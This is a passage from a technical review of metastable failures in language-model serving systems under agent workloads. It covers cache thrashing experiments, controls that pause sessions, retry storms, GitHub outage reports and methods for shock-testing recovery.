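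Computers in the 1960s had a similar problem when they ran more programs at once than their memory could hold. Peter Denning explained this problem, known as thrashing, in 1968 and proposed suspending some programs until the rest fitted. Several groups had noticed the loop in agent servers before November 2026. *KAIROS* (2026), for example, reports that slowing a processor down to save power can set off thrashing and end up wasting power. Whether the loop outlasts its trigger remained to be tested.

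### Paired runs with and without a burst

Huang and Liu ran two vLLM servers with the model Qwen3-8B for 90 minutes and sent both the same sessions at the same times. The normal load was about 70 percent of what the servers could handle with a working cache. Between minutes 15 and 20, one server also received a burst of about 16 extra sessions, which raised its arrival rate to 2.5 times normal.

In 9 of 12 such pairs, only the server with the burst collapsed, and it stayed collapsed to the end. Both servers collapsed in two pairs and neither did in one.

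On the collapsed servers, the share of prompt tokens that came from the cache fell from about 95 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. Only the instructions shared by all sessions still came from the cache. The servers completed about 0.4 calls a second, no more than with the cache switched off, while the arriving sessions needed almost 0.9. More than 100 sessions were open by the end, compared with fewer than 10 on the healthy servers. In 7 of the 11 collapsed runs with a burst, every session from the burst had already finished, so ordinary sessions were sustaining the overload.

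Minute-by-minute data from one pair show the loop starting. Before the burst, the open sessions' conversations would have filled about 60 percent of the cache. Five minutes after the burst ended, they needed 1.4 times the cache's capacity, and by the end they needed 4.8 times. On the server without the burst, they never needed more than 83 percent of it.

The two servers that collapsed without a burst lasted 25 and 30 minutes, so chance variation in arrivals can be enough to trigger a collapse at this load. Huang and Liu point to ten other runs without a burst, at a slightly higher load, that all stayed healthy. But those runs lasted only 30 minutes, which is too short to rule out similarly late collapses. Bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions each caused a collapse, but one of 17 did not, presumably because the outcome also depends on how far along the other sessions are.

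To check that the cache was responsible, Huang and Liu repeated the experiment with caching switched off. They had to cut arrivals to about a quarter of the original rate, because a server without a cache could not have handled the full load. After a burst of the same size, the backlog rose to between 17 and 43 sessions and then shrank. By the end, two of the four servers were back to normal and the other two were still catching up, so this was a slow recovery rather than a metastable failure.

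The size of the trigger needed to cause a collapse depended on the software. SGLang, another widely used program for serving models, withstood a two-minute doubling of arrivals in all four runs, whereas vLLM had collapsed in 4 of 10. The larger burst from the paired experiment made all four SGLang servers collapse, while their four twins stayed healthy.

Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, found the same failure with both programs, on two types of processor and with two models. In each of 30 runs, they sent a burst of 200 sessions. Every time, the server stopped finding conversations in its cache and had not recovered when the run ended about two hours later. The 30 matching runs without a burst all stayed healthy. A burst of 200 sessions is extreme, but much smaller ones also caused the failure. In tests at one load, with three runs at each burst size, 40 extra sessions did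 no lasting harm in any run, 50 caused a collapse in one run, and 60 caused a collapse in all three.

They also caused the failure by slowing the tools, without adding any sessions. When every tool call took 30 seconds longer for 15 minutes, one of three servers collapsed. When the slowdown lasted 30 minutes, all three collapsed and stayed that way for more than an hour and a half after the tools returned to normal speed. Little's law explains this, because an agent keeps its session open while it waits for a tool, just as it does while it waits for the model. A temporary problem in an outside service can therefore cause a failure in the model server that continues after the service recovers.

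### Removing the sessions that the burst left behind

Lu and colleagues used a different arrangement, in which one processor reads the prompts and another generates the answers. They replayed 216 recorded agent sessions, with the original pauses for tool calls, at a normal rate of 3.3 new sessions a minute. The server used only a twelfth of its prompt-reading capacity, so the usual measures showed little sign of trouble.

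The server recovered within twenty minutes when arrivals rose by a third for ten minutes, but it did not recover when they doubled for ten minutes. In the second case, the share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from 95 to 27 percent, and the median wait for the first token of an answer rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute. Goodput, which here counts only sessions that finished without excessive delay, was 17 sessions an hour among those that started in the hour after the surge, about 88 percent below the 138 without the surge. The server still completed 80 percent as many calls as it would have without the surge, but far too slowly for most sessions to count.

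Lu and colleagues ran another surge to find out what sustained the failure, this time with short sessions arriving at four times the normal rate. When the surge ended, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the surge. In one run they terminated those 65 sessions, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other they let the sessions finish, which took up to 25 minutes, and ordinary sessions also piled up during that time. The cache recovered briefly when the last of the surge sessions finished, but ordinary sessions kept accumulating. An hour after the surge, there were 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions as in a run without a surge.

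This is good evidence that the accumulated sessions keep the failure going, since removing them ended it while new sessions arrived as before. It is weaker evidence about how to rescue a server that has been down for an hour, because Lu and colleagues removed the sessions at the moment the surge ended, when the median wait was 9 seconds and had not yet reached a minute. Each version of the experiment also appears to have been run only once.

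### How far arrivals have to fall

A collapsed server can work off its backlog only if new sessions bring less work than it can do without a cache. Huang and Liu calculated this limit from separate measurements with caching switched off. Each prompt token took about 0.146 milliseconds. A session sends about 540,000 tokens over its 25 calls, because each call repeats the conversation so far, so it needs about 78 seconds of the server's time. The server can then complete at most

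1 / 78 ≈ 0.013 sessions per second.

With a working cache, the server can complete about 0.05 per second. The loop can cut this to about a quarter, so any load between 0.013 and 0.05 leaves the server vulnerable. The experiment's load of 0.035 was well inside this range and brought 2.7 seconds of uncached work every second.

Huang and Liu tested the limit by collapsing a server and then reducing the arrival rate. The backlog of work shrank when sessions arrived at 0.006 a second, stayed about level at 0.010 and grew at 0.014. By the formula, the backlog should have shrunk by almost 800 seconds of work an hour at 0.010, so the true limit for this server was probably nearer 0.010 than 0.013. Even at the lowest arrival rate, the cache did not recover within two hours.

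Lu and colleagues describe the same balance with an equation for the number of open sessions. If D(N) is the rate at which sessions finish when N are open, then

dN/dt = arrival rate − D(N).

With few sessions open, D rises with N because more agents are making calls. Once the agents' conversations outgrow the cache, D falls, eventually leveling off at the rate the server can sustain with little benefit from the cache. If the arrival rate is between this low level and D's peak, it equals D at two values of N. The smaller value is the healthy state, and the larger is a tipping point beyond which sessions start faster than they finish and N keeps growing. At a higher arrival rate, the two values are closer together, so a smaller surge can push the server past the tipping point.

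Lu and colleagues simulated servers that had collapsed after a surge in arrivals, starting from identical states and varying only what happened next. The normal arrival rate was half the overload point, the highest load a server could carry without a surge, and the surge had quadrupled that rate. Every server recovered when arrivals then fell to a tenth of the overload point, but none recovered at a fifth. To bring the servers back this way, an operator would have had to turn away more than three fifths of normal traffic.

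Valse and Jannesari show that a collapsed server may not recover when its load is cut to slightly below the rate at which it still completes sessions. They express rates as multiples of what their server could complete without a cache. At a load of 1.65, the collapsed servers still completed between 1.3 and 1.4, more than the 1.0 expected without a cache. After a cut to 1.15, all three test servers were still collapsed 105 minutes later. After a cut to 0.85, the backlog shrank, but so slowly that, by their model, it would take almost seven hours to clear.

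The completion rate is misleading because sessions that need only a few calls finish while longer ones accumulate. As the queue grows, each agent waits longer between calls. New sessions keep joining, so the server spends much of its time on first and second calls, whose conversations are still short and take little compute to process.

Valse and Jannesari derive the size of this effect for a server that handles calls in order of arrival and never finds anything in its cache. Let λ be the arrival rate, cₖ the server time for a session's k-th call, and Gₖ the share of sessions that get as far as that call. In an overload, each wait in the queue ends up z times as long as the one before, where z solves

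λ × (c₁G₁/z + c₂G₂/z² + c₃G₃/z³ + …) = 1.

Agents now on their third call started three waits ago. Those waits were shorter, so fewer sessions started during each, and dividing by z³ accounts for this. When z = 1, the queue stays the same length, and the equation gives the same limit as Huang and Liu's calculation, one session divided by the total time it needs.

Completion counts can also understate what the server can sustain without a cache. When Valse and Jannesari gave almost every session exactly 20 calls, hardly any sessions were short enough to finish early. At a load of 1.65, completions nearly stopped for about 40 minutes after the burst, then came in a wave, and later settled at 0.5 to 0.6, about half of what the server could sustain without a cache. Operators deciding how far to cut traffic are therefore better off measuring the load an uncached session puts on the server than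 counting completed sessions.

### Limiting new sessions or pausing old ones

The obvious way to reduce the number of open sessions is to make new ones wait. Huang and Liu compared this with pausing sessions already under way. They collapsed servers with a four-minute doubling of arrivals, waited until minute 20, and then switched on one of several controls until minute 60. The same seven arrival patterns led to a collapse before every control was switched on, which makes these runs directly comparable:

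| Control | Runs recovered | Time to recover | Sessions from the next 20 minutes that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 7 | – | 0 of 349 |
| Limit on new sessions only | 1 of 7 | More than 20 min | 32 of 349 |
| Limit adjusted by response time, with pausing | 5 of 7 | 14–25 min | 274 of 349 |
| Fixed number of sessions, with pausing | 7 of 7 | Up to 6 min | All |
| Token budget, with pausing | 7 of 7 | Less than 5 min | All |

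A limit on new sessions does not close the ones already open. When the controls started, 29 to 48 sessions were open, in a cache with room for 18. They still had 421 to 831 calls to make, which would take 18 to 35 minutes at 0.4 calls a second. Until enough of those sessions have finished, nearly every call has to be recomputed. Some of the other six runs might have recovered if they had continued past minute 60, but agents would have been waiting all that time.

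Pausing takes effect almost at once. A gateway, a program in front of the server, waits until an agent's tool has returned and then holds back the agent's next call, so no running call is interrupted. The server can discard paused conversations from the cache, and the remaining ones fit again. Throughput then rises to about three times the collapsed rate. A paused session usually makes only one uncached call, when it resumes, which takes about two seconds of work. Without pausing, every call would be uncached. Users still face considerable delays. With the token budget, sessions that started in the 20 minutes after control began took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 on a healthy server.

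The token budget limits the combined length of the active conversations. The gateway pauses sessions when together they need more than 95 percent of the cache, and admits sessions only while the total stays within 75 percent. A fixed limit on the number of sessions worked equally well in the table because all the sessions had the same shape. Huang and Liu also ran a test in which short sessions gave way to long ones after half an hour, without any burst. Limits of 22 and 34 sessions worked comfortably for the short sessions but let the server collapse when the long ones came. Limits of 10 and 14 prevented the collapse but kept many short sessions waiting unnecessarily, while the token budget avoided both problems.

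In a test with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and sessions modeled on recorded ones, three collapsed servers all recovered with the token budget, but none recovered with a fixed limit set under lighter load. Pausing cannot help if a server is too small for its traffic. In another test with that model, the budget restored the cache, but the queue kept growing because sessions arrived slightly faster than even a healthy server could complete them.

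Valse and Jannesari also tested whether a server stays healthy after the control is removed. They imposed a limit with pausing on nine collapsed servers and removed it once the queue had been empty for five minutes. All nine recovered and stayed healthy under the same load for the rest of the run, which lasted another 43 to 79 minutes. Paused sessions waited 6 to 9 minutes on average. Refusing new sessions was much more disruptive. Both test servers were still collapsed after refusing all new sessions for ten minutes. Doing so for an hour cleared them, but turned away more than 350 sessions in each run.

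### What BASIN adds

Lu and colleagues designed BASIN, a scheduler that never pauses a session after admitting it. Like the token budget, it limits the combined length of conversations, but it reserves space for the maximum length each session is likely to reach. A session can grow from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens, so a gateway that counts only present length may admit too many sessions. BASIN predicts the maximum from the text of the task and the length of the first prompt. These predictions are only moderately accurate, and in simulation, perfect ones would have raised goodput by 10 to 51 percent.

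The same prediction determines who goes first. Each session receives a number when it arrives, and BASIN serves the lowest number first:

priority = arrival time in seconds + predicted maximum in tokens / 30.

A session expected to reach 40,000 tokens has 1,333 seconds added to its arrival time, and one expected to reach 10,000 has 333 added. The small session can overtake the large one if it arrives up to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, later. A session's adjusted arrival time never changes, so new sessions can't push a large one back indefinitely.

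BASIN also enlarges the cache by storing conversations in idle memory on the processors that generate answers. If arrivals have long exceeded what the server can complete, and the first session in line has waited 15 minutes, BASIN starts to drop sessions from the end of the line.

Lu and colleagues ran a simpler version on real processors. It made no predictions and served sessions in order of arrival. In four surge scenarios it achieved between 1.2 and 1.7 times the goodput of Continuum, an existing scheduler that also favours older sessions and keeps their conversations cached. They ran the full design only in simulation. When they switched it on 20 to 30 minutes after a surge had collapsed the simulated server, 99.9 percent of sessions eventually finished. The backlog took between 103 and 128 minutes to fall to 60 sessions.

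This recovery is consistent with the finding that limits on new sessions rarely rescue a collapsed server, even though BASIN includes such a limit. When Lu and colleagues removed parts of BASIN one at a time, leaving out the limit on new sessions made almost no difference to the recovery, but leaving out the priority order inside the server cut goodput to 36 percent of the full design's. The order probably works much like pausing. A session with a high number has to wait for its next call while those ahead of it finish, so fewer conversations compete for the cache at once. In both results, then, a collapsed server recovers when some of the sessions already under way have to wait. The recovery times can't be compared, because the servers, the loads and the definitions of recovery all differ.

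### How close the tests come to real use

All three papers are preprints, and none has evidence from a production service. Their sessions were either synthetic or replayed from recordings. A replayed agent makes the same calls however long it has to wait, whereas a live one might hit a time limit, switch tools or start over.

Synthetic sessions may also wait for tools longer than real ones do. Valse and Jannesari used an average wait of five seconds and note that the median in recordings of real agents is between 15 and 33 times shorter. With shorter waits, fewer sessions are open at once and the server has less time to discard a conversation. But Lu and colleagues replayed recordings with a median gap of only 0.42 seconds between calls, and their server still collapsed. So the five-second pauses do not cause the failure, although they may make it easier to trigger.

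Conversation length probably works in the opposite direction. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use, describes long loops of calls that run without human input, with high but not perfect cache hit rates. Huang and Liu found a median of 136,000 tokens per call in its data. The cache in their main experiment would hold fewer than three such conversations, and each one lost would take far more computation to rebuild. Unlike the single servers in these two experiments, commercial services have larger caches, spread sessions over many servers and can add machines. Extra memory alone may not prevent collapse. When Huang and Liu let servers move conversations to the computer's main memory, which more than tripled the space, four of six still collapsed after a burst, although they took longer to do so.

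The evidence is also thinner for larger models. With Qwen3-32B at a load it could normally handle, one of four bursts caused a lasting collapse within the 40-minute runs, and one longer run collapsed without any burst.

No client in these experiments retried or abandoned a call. Valse and Jannesari point out that retries would add load to a collapsed server and that abandoned sessions would relieve it, so either could change the outcome. With retries, the two loops could also start each other. A server that has lost its cache answers more slowly, which can push calls past their timeouts, and the resulting retry storm would keep sessions open even longer.

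## When many agents depend on the same services

Thousands of agents may run the same retry code on the same model, and some of them may be waiting for others to finish. *Load Shedding Was Built for Humans. Agents Amplify the Storm You're Shedding*, an essay on tianpan.co, argues that this makes agents much more dangerous callers than people. They retry "on the same clock", and when one tool fails they replan and send their requests to another service. The essay is by a practitioner and contains no measurements. Its claims are plausible, but synchronized or redirected load causes a metastable failure only if something keeps producing that load after the trigger ends.

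### Agents that retry in step

Suppose a service can complete 100 calls a second, normally receives 80, and refuses any call that arrives when 50 others are waiting. A network fault makes calls from 1,000 agents fail at the same moment. Each agent then retries at exactly ten-second intervals until it gets an answer.

The retries arrive all at once. The service accepts about 50, refuses the rest, and processes the extra calls within about three seconds. For the next seven seconds it has spare capacity but no retries to process. At 50 calls per wave, clearing all 1,000 takes 20 waves, or a little over three minutes. If the agents spread their retries evenly, the service could use its spare capacity continuously and would clear most of them within a minute. Synchronized retries slow the recovery but don't prevent it.

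The failure would continue only if each wave caused at least as many new failures as it cleared. That could happen if the wave crashed the service. If a restart took five seconds, 400 new calls would fail in the meantime and join the retries. The next wave would arrive five seconds after the restart and crash the service again, so the service would be down half the time, long after the network fault had ended.

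### A test with 100 simultaneous failovers

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports a retry storm that it describes as self-sustaining. Pandey and Singh work at Metriqual, whose gateway passes model calls to several providers and switches to another when one fails. In their stress test, 100 scripted conversations lost their main provider at the same time, and the proxy sent all of them to Google's Gemini, on a free tier that allowed 15 requests a minute. After each refusal, the program waited exactly two seconds and tried again. Pandey and Singh write that this cycle repeats indefinitely and permanently locked them out of the fallback.

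A hundred conversations retrying every two seconds make 3,000 calls a minute. Whether that prevents recovery depends on how the provider counts calls. If refused calls use no quota, 15 conversations get an answer every minute and stop retrying, so all 100 have an answer in about seven minutes. Recovery takes the same time if refused calls count but the provider resets the count each minute, because the first 15 calls of every minute succeed.

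A lockout would be permanent only under a stricter rule, in which the provider counts every attempt in the previous 60 seconds, including those it refused. Even a single conversation, at 30 attempts a minute, would lock itself out under that rule. Pandey and Singh don't say which rule applied or how many calls got through.

They do report that the retries used up the local network sockets (the connection points an operating system provides) and that their proxy crashed. A crashed proxy can stay down regardless of how the provider counts calls, so the lasting failure may have been on their own side.

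Their evidence for the remedy is also weaker than they suggest. They call exponential backoff with jitter "necessary and sufficient" to solve the problem. With this method, waits roughly double after each failure and include a random extra delay. But their published settings allow five attempts, with waits totaling at most 36 seconds. Under a limit of 15 requests a minute, at most 30 calls could get through in that time, so at least 70 of the 100 conversations would have run out of attempts. The 750 failovers that later ran without a dropped connection used Anthropic as the only fallback, and the change of provider may explain much of the improvement.

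*Failure Atlas*, a companion paper by the same researchers (Pandey and Singh, 2026), gives a different account of the storm. It describes agents that retried every second after a brief server error, and a test setup with a mock provider. It reports that 25 percent of requests failed permanently. If the other 75 percent got through, the cycle was not self-sustaining. Pandey and Singh acknowledge a bias towards failures they discovered themselves.

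The programs in this test retried by a fixed rule. When the model decides whether to retry, agents' retries should become unsynchronized sooner, because each agent waits a different time for its model to respond. In the last run of *ContinuityBench*, the middle half of the answers from the ordinary failover system took between about 3 and 7 seconds. With delays like these, agents that had been retrying together every two seconds would have lost most of that synchronization after one round. Retries by the client library or the tool wrapper don't wait for the model.

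### Agents that choose the same substitute

Replanning can shift an overload to another service. Suppose two equivalent search services each receive 60 calls a second and can each complete 90. If one fails and 57 percent of its calls move to the other, the second service receives 60 + 34 = 94 calls a second, more than it can complete. The 57 percent figure comes from Iannillo and colleagues, who did not measure moves between providers.

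The second service is now overloaded by about 4 calls a second. After ten minutes it has a backlog of about 2,500 calls. What happens once engineers have repaired the first service depends on how long agents continue to avoid it:

| How long agents avoid the repaired service | Calls per second to the first service | Calls per second to the second service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose afresh for every call | 60 | 60 | The backlog clears in about 85 seconds |
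| Until their session ends | 26, rising to 60 | 94, falling to 60 | Recovery takes about as long as a session, or somewhat longer |
| Indefinitely, because of notes shared between sessions | 26 | 94 | The second service stays overloaded |

New sessions start without memory of the failure, so the load gradually returns. The slow second service makes the old sessions last longer, which delays the return but doesn't stop it.

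Shared notes could prolong the overload after the first service recovers. If agents record that the first service is broken, and later agents read the note and stay away, no one discovers that it works again. The second service would remain overloaded even though the two together could complete 180 calls a second and receive only 120, as they did before the failure. This would be a metastable failure, sustained by missing information. It would end if agents also gave up on the slow service and went back to the first.

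But agents that return to a service can overload it again. Suppose each service normally receives 75 calls a second instead of 60, and 57 percent of a service's calls move to the other whenever it is overloaded. After the first service fails, the second receives 118 calls a second. Once the first is working again, calls moving back from the second raise the first's load to 99. The next two shifts raise the second's load to 107 and then the first's to 104. The overloaded service always receives more than its capacity of 90, so the swings continue, even though the total demand of 150 is well below the combined capacity. At 60 calls a second each, the swings stop once agents return to the first service, because it then receives only about 80.

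These swings resemble those of the gaming platform's cluster manager. They depend on two strong assumptions: that an overloaded service fails most of its calls and that agents respond at nearly the same time. If agents notice the overload at different moments, some will leave early enough to relieve the service before the rest do.

When agents share a model, more of the displaced calls go to the same substitute. If the 34 displaced calls a second were spread evenly over ten substitutes, each would receive only three or four more, but a substitute that every agent picks receives all 34. Some indirect evidence suggests that agents on one model can be swayed together. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, listing "retry" as the first option lowered the retry rates of two models by 17 to 27 percentage points. Reordering a widely used tool list might similarly shift many agents at once, but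 the experiment did not test which substitute tool agents choose.

### Agents that wait for other agents

Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. If a helper is stuck waiting for a tool, the agent that delegated to it has to wait too. The delay alone does no lasting harm. *ToolSched* (2026), a paper on agents that share one computer, points out that a language model is almost entirely insensitive to when a tool result arrives, because the result is just more text to read. After a ten-minute outage, a chain of waiting agents could resume ten minutes late without having sent any extra calls.

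A limit on how many agents can run at once can turn such a delay into a permanent failure. Suppose a company can run 100 agents at a time. Each coordinating agent hands part of its task to a helper, which needs its own slot. Normally 30 coordinators and 30 helpers are running. If a burst of tasks fills all 100 slots with coordinators, no helper can start and no coordinator can finish. The agents stay stuck even if no new tasks arrive after the burst, so this state is strongly metastable in the sense of Haeberlen and his co-authors. An operator has to stop some coordinators or add slots.

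Time limits can also create a feedback loop. A coordinator may give up on a slow helper and start a second one while the first is still working. Both then call the tool that caused the delay, which slows other helpers and leads their coordinators to replace them too. If each helper can have one replacement, the load can double, so the earlier bound guarantees recovery only when the load without replacements is below half of the tool's capacity.

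The replacement may also have to repeat a lot of work. *HiveMind* (2026), which deals with many coding agents sharing one model service, estimates that a single session uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls. When a call fails partway through, the agent typically can't recover, and a restart loses the context it has built up.

### Why agents may be easier on a service

Agents that make one call at a time call less often when the service slows down, which can greatly reduce the load on it. Suppose 300 agents each wait five seconds between an answer and their next call. Together they send 50 calls a second when answers take one second, but only 10 when answers take 25 seconds. Agents can also read an instruction to wait in an error message, or finish without the tool, as Iannillo and colleagues' agents sometimes did.

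Switching to another model can also help. On August 27, 2026, a fault at a provider disrupted one of the models in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, and at the peak more than half of the requests to that model failed. GitHub (2026) reports that requests using the automatic setting, which chose a different model, were unaffected. The other models evidently had enough capacity for them.

The brake depends on slow answers, but a service can refuse calls very quickly. If it refuses each call within a tenth of a second and the tool wrapper retries one second later, the same 300 agents send about 270 calls a second. Each conversation in *ContinuityBench* also made only one call at a time. The brake doesn't limit how many new sessions people start, either.

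Even agents that can wait may not do so. Liu and colleagues found that models' decisions after a timeout varied with the model and the wording, and tianpan.co claims that most agent frameworks do not tell the model how long the service has asked callers to wait. *ToolSched* warns that agents on a shared computer may retry continuously because they don't recognise that they are competing for resources, whereas people usually notice and coordinate. The claims from tianpan.co and *ToolSched* are reasons for concern, but they are not measurements of how often these problems occur.

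### Outages at GitHub and elsewhere

The closest published case comes from GitHub, which hosts software projects. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. On August 17, a new peak in traffic overloaded the load balancers in one data centre, and login checks began to fail across many services. According to Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's account, most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the service that issues access tokens for Copilot did not fully recover until 21:02.

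Slow replies had exposed a bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor, that could turn a failed token request into a loop of many more. Traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers ended the overload by reducing retries in GitHub's gateway, blocking token requests, and then gradually letting them back in. When traffic is amplified tenfold, the earlier bound guarantees recovery only if the normal load is below a tenth of capacity.

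This was probably a metastable failure. GitHub's chief technology officer writes in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* that engineers had to deal with the retry loop before they could safely restore traffic. But GitHub does not say when the original cause of the slow replies ended, so the retries may have sustained the overload for less than the four and a half hours between the two recovery times.

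The retries came from ordinary client code, and nothing in GitHub's account suggests that a model chose to send them. Copilot kept working through GitHub's command-line tool and its app, which also suggests a fault in particular clients. Agents may have contributed to the traffic peak that started the outage, but GitHub doesn't say how much. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) notes that the gateway and the editor had separate retry behaviours. Engineers can't update everyone's editor during an outage, so they had to stop the editor's retries from the server side.

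An outage at GitHub on August 6 shows how shifting traffic can spread a failure. A routine deployment briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the traffic that moved to the remaining sites overloaded them, as in the two-service illustration. Later, the machines that run automated jobs received jobs that were no longer valid and kept retrying them instead of doing useful work. Engineers had to change the software to clear what GitHub calls "a self-amplifying backlog". Here too, infrastructure software produced the traffic shift and the retries.

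Other reports mention agent traffic but describe only ordinary overload. GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) describes a surge on February 9 that exceeded an internal rate limit and caused failures for 154,000 users over about six hours. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026), rate limits that were too low for demand caused agent steps to fail the next day for about half of the VS Code users who had selected Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases, service returned to normal once GitHub adjusted the limits.

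GitHub (2025) describes an earlier outage that involved retries but not agents. In August 2025, retry queues overwhelmed the load balancers of its search service. Engineers relieved the overload by slowing another process, almost two hours before they fixed the faulty connections that had started it, so the retries did not outlast their trigger. The post-mortem of a March 2026 outage at Anthropic, copied in Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), attributes the outage to a network problem and mentions neither retries nor agents.

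None of these reports describes a lasting failure that agents kept going by deciding to retry or replan. This is only weak evidence that such failures don't occur, because public reports are short and a service's operators can't easily tell whether a model chose to repeat a call or the surrounding program repeated it automatically.

### Experiments with live agents

To test whether agents can sustain such a failure, an experiment would need live agents that decide what to do after each failure, a shared service that their calls can overload, and a trigger that ends while the agents continue. No published experiment appears to have combined all three:

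| Experiment | Agents decide what to do after a failure | Their calls can overload a shared service | The trigger ends and observation continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues, faulty tools | Yes, one agent at a time | No | Rarely, as 99.5% of faults were permanent |
| Zhang and Wang, retries to a model server | No | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and Liu, long sessions and the cache | No | Yes | Yes |
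| Pandey and Singh, failover | No, fixed code retried | Yes | Not reported for the storm |

*S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four live agents wrote to the same shared data and a retry loop handled conflicts between them. The loop ended correctly in all 479 trials, but the runs took about three times as long as those without it. The test was meant to check that the software followed its specification. It did not test for metastable failure, since it included no overload or temporary disturbance, and four agents are too few to show how thousands would behave.

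## Testing for metastable failure with deliberate shocks

To find out whether a healthy system also has a degraded state it could get stuck in, engineers can disturb it on purpose, end the disturbance and see whether service returns. Two of the experiments on language-model servers show what a careful test involves:

| | Zhang and Wang, retries | Valse and Jannesari, lost cache |
|---|---|---|
| Steady load | 2 minutes at 0.6 times capacity | 20 minutes at, for example, 1.35 times what the server could complete without a cache |
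| Shock | 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds | 200 extra sessions within a minute |
| Observation at the old load | 12 minutes | About two hours |
| Comparison run | The same calls with retries off | The same sessions without the burst |
| Rule for the verdict | Recovered if two successive minutes each have 98% of calls answered on time and almost no queue | Stuck if, in the last 50 minutes, the server recomputes prompts about as fast as it would without a cache and the backlog keeps growing |

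### The shock protocol

Engineers first have to measure capacity, because they set the test load as a fraction of it. Zhang and Wang raised the load by half every five minutes until the queue grew steadily. With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened at 3.39 calls a second. The queue was growing by 0.61 calls a second, so the server was completing 2.78.

After the shock, the load has to return to its earlier level, or the test will only show ordinary overload. Engineers then have to watch the system for longer than the callers' timeout, since timeouts start the retries, and for longer than the system would need to clear its backlog without the suspected loop. That clearing time was 455 seconds for Zhang and Wang, who watched for 720. Isaacs and colleagues watched a simulated server for half an hour, though without retries it would have cleared its full 150-place queue in 30 seconds.

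It can be hard to tell when the shock has ended. In 24 of Valse and Jannesari's 30 runs with a burst, between 3 and 30 of the extra sessions were still open at the end, so those runs alone can't show that the failure outlasted its trigger. Better evidence comes from 16 other stuck runs, in which the last of the trigger's sessions left 9 to 104 minutes before the end. In 15 of those 16 runs, no later call's conversation was in the cache.

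An identical system that receives the same load without the shock shows whether the shocked system would have failed anyway. Huang and Liu used such pairs to show that a past burst can leave two servers in different states even when their later load is the same. A further run repeats the shock with the suspected feedback loop, such as retries, switched off. If the system recovers without retries but stays down with them, the retries are sustaining the failure.

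Experimenters should write down the rule for calling a run recovered or stuck before the first run, because a noisy graph is easy to read either way afterwards. Valse and Jannesari did this, but their rule was too strict. It counted only 23 of the 30 collapsed servers as stuck, because the backlog in the other seven grew more slowly than the rule required. As a result, one of their ten test loads failed the test under this rule, and they reported it as a failure.

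In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu and colleagues used a rule that also distinguishes a trapped server from one that is recovering slowly or simply overloaded. They compared the last two 20-minute windows of each run. If delays were long in both windows, they classified the server as trapped when its delays had fallen by less than a quarter and its cache hit rate was at least 10 percentage points below its pre-surge level. They classified it as overloaded if the hit rate had held up, and as recovering if the delays were shrinking.

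Repeated runs can limit how likely recovery is, though no finite test can rule it out. Valse and Jannesari counted 50 stuck runs, about 100 hours in all, and none recovered. If each run had a probability p of recovering, the chance of seeing no recovery in 50 runs would be (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent, so p is probably lower than that over the time they watched. The estimate is less certain because the runs shared some arrival patterns, and it applies only to servers that take calls in order of arrival. When the server favoured calls with more of their prompt in the cache, 4 of 9 stuck runs recovered on their own.

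### Recovery time as a gauge

A shock test shows whether a system recovers from one shock at one load. The recovery time can also indicate how close the system is to metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* models the system as a Markov chain and solves linear equations to calculate the expected time for a full queue to drain. This time rises sharply as the settings approach the metastable region, whether through a longer queue, more arrivals or slower processing.

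A long drain time does not prove that a system is metastable. Longer queues take longer to drain in any system, and a server that receives too much work may take exponentially long to empty. The paper therefore bases its definition on the escape probability, the chance that a system starting in one state reaches another given state before returning to the first.

The server with 9.5 arrivals and 10 completions a second shows how this works. Suppose it has room for 100 requests and nobody retries. With r = 10 / 9.5, a standard formula for random walks gives the chance that an empty queue, once a request arrives, fills up before it empties again:

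(r − 1) / (r^100 − 1) ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,200.

The healthy state is therefore very hard to leave. Once a full queue starts to shrink, it has about a 5 percent chance of emptying before it fills again. A queue of 50, the midpoint, has about a 3 percent chance of emptying or filling before it returns to 50. The full state is no harder to leave than the midpoint, so this system isn't metastable. Retries change this by making a shrinking queue grow again, so the system is much less likely to leave the full state.

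The paper defines a system as metastable if the escape probabilities between its healthy state and its full state are both far smaller than the probability that the system, starting from any other state, reaches one of those two before returning to where it started. Such a system settles quickly into one of the two states and rarely moves between them.

Eigenvalues express the same thing in the form of rates. Suppose a system leaves its degraded state after ten hours on average and its healthy state after a thousand. If we ignore all other states, the rates of leaving are 0.1 and 0.001 an hour, and the two eigenvalues of this chain have sizes zero and 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101. After t hours, the influence of the starting state has shrunk in proportion to e^(−0.101t), so it halves about every seven hours. That is extremely slow for a server that answers requests in seconds, so 0.101 an hour counts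 as close to zero.

*Formal Analysis* proves that in a chain with two metastable states, the second eigenvalue is roughly one divided by the average time the chain takes to leave the less persistent one, here 1 / 10 = 0.1. In the paper's example, this eigenvalue is close to zero at 9.5 arrivals a second but clearly not at 8. Eigenvalues also have a practical advantage over the linear equations for the drain time, which become numerically unstable near the metastable region, where engineers need them most.

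### Small shocks and large ones

The calculated drain time assumes that the queue starts full. Operators testing a live service usually choose a milder shock, and a quick recovery from it doesn't show that a larger one is safe.

A small model by Haeberlen and his co-authors makes the point well. Time passes in rounds, the server completes up to three requests a round, and the queue has room for ten. When more than four requests are waiting, the excess leads to retries, up to three a round. Their equations give these results for a single spike, after which no new requests arrive:

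| Requests in the spike | Rounds until the system is empty |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 |
| 10 | Never |

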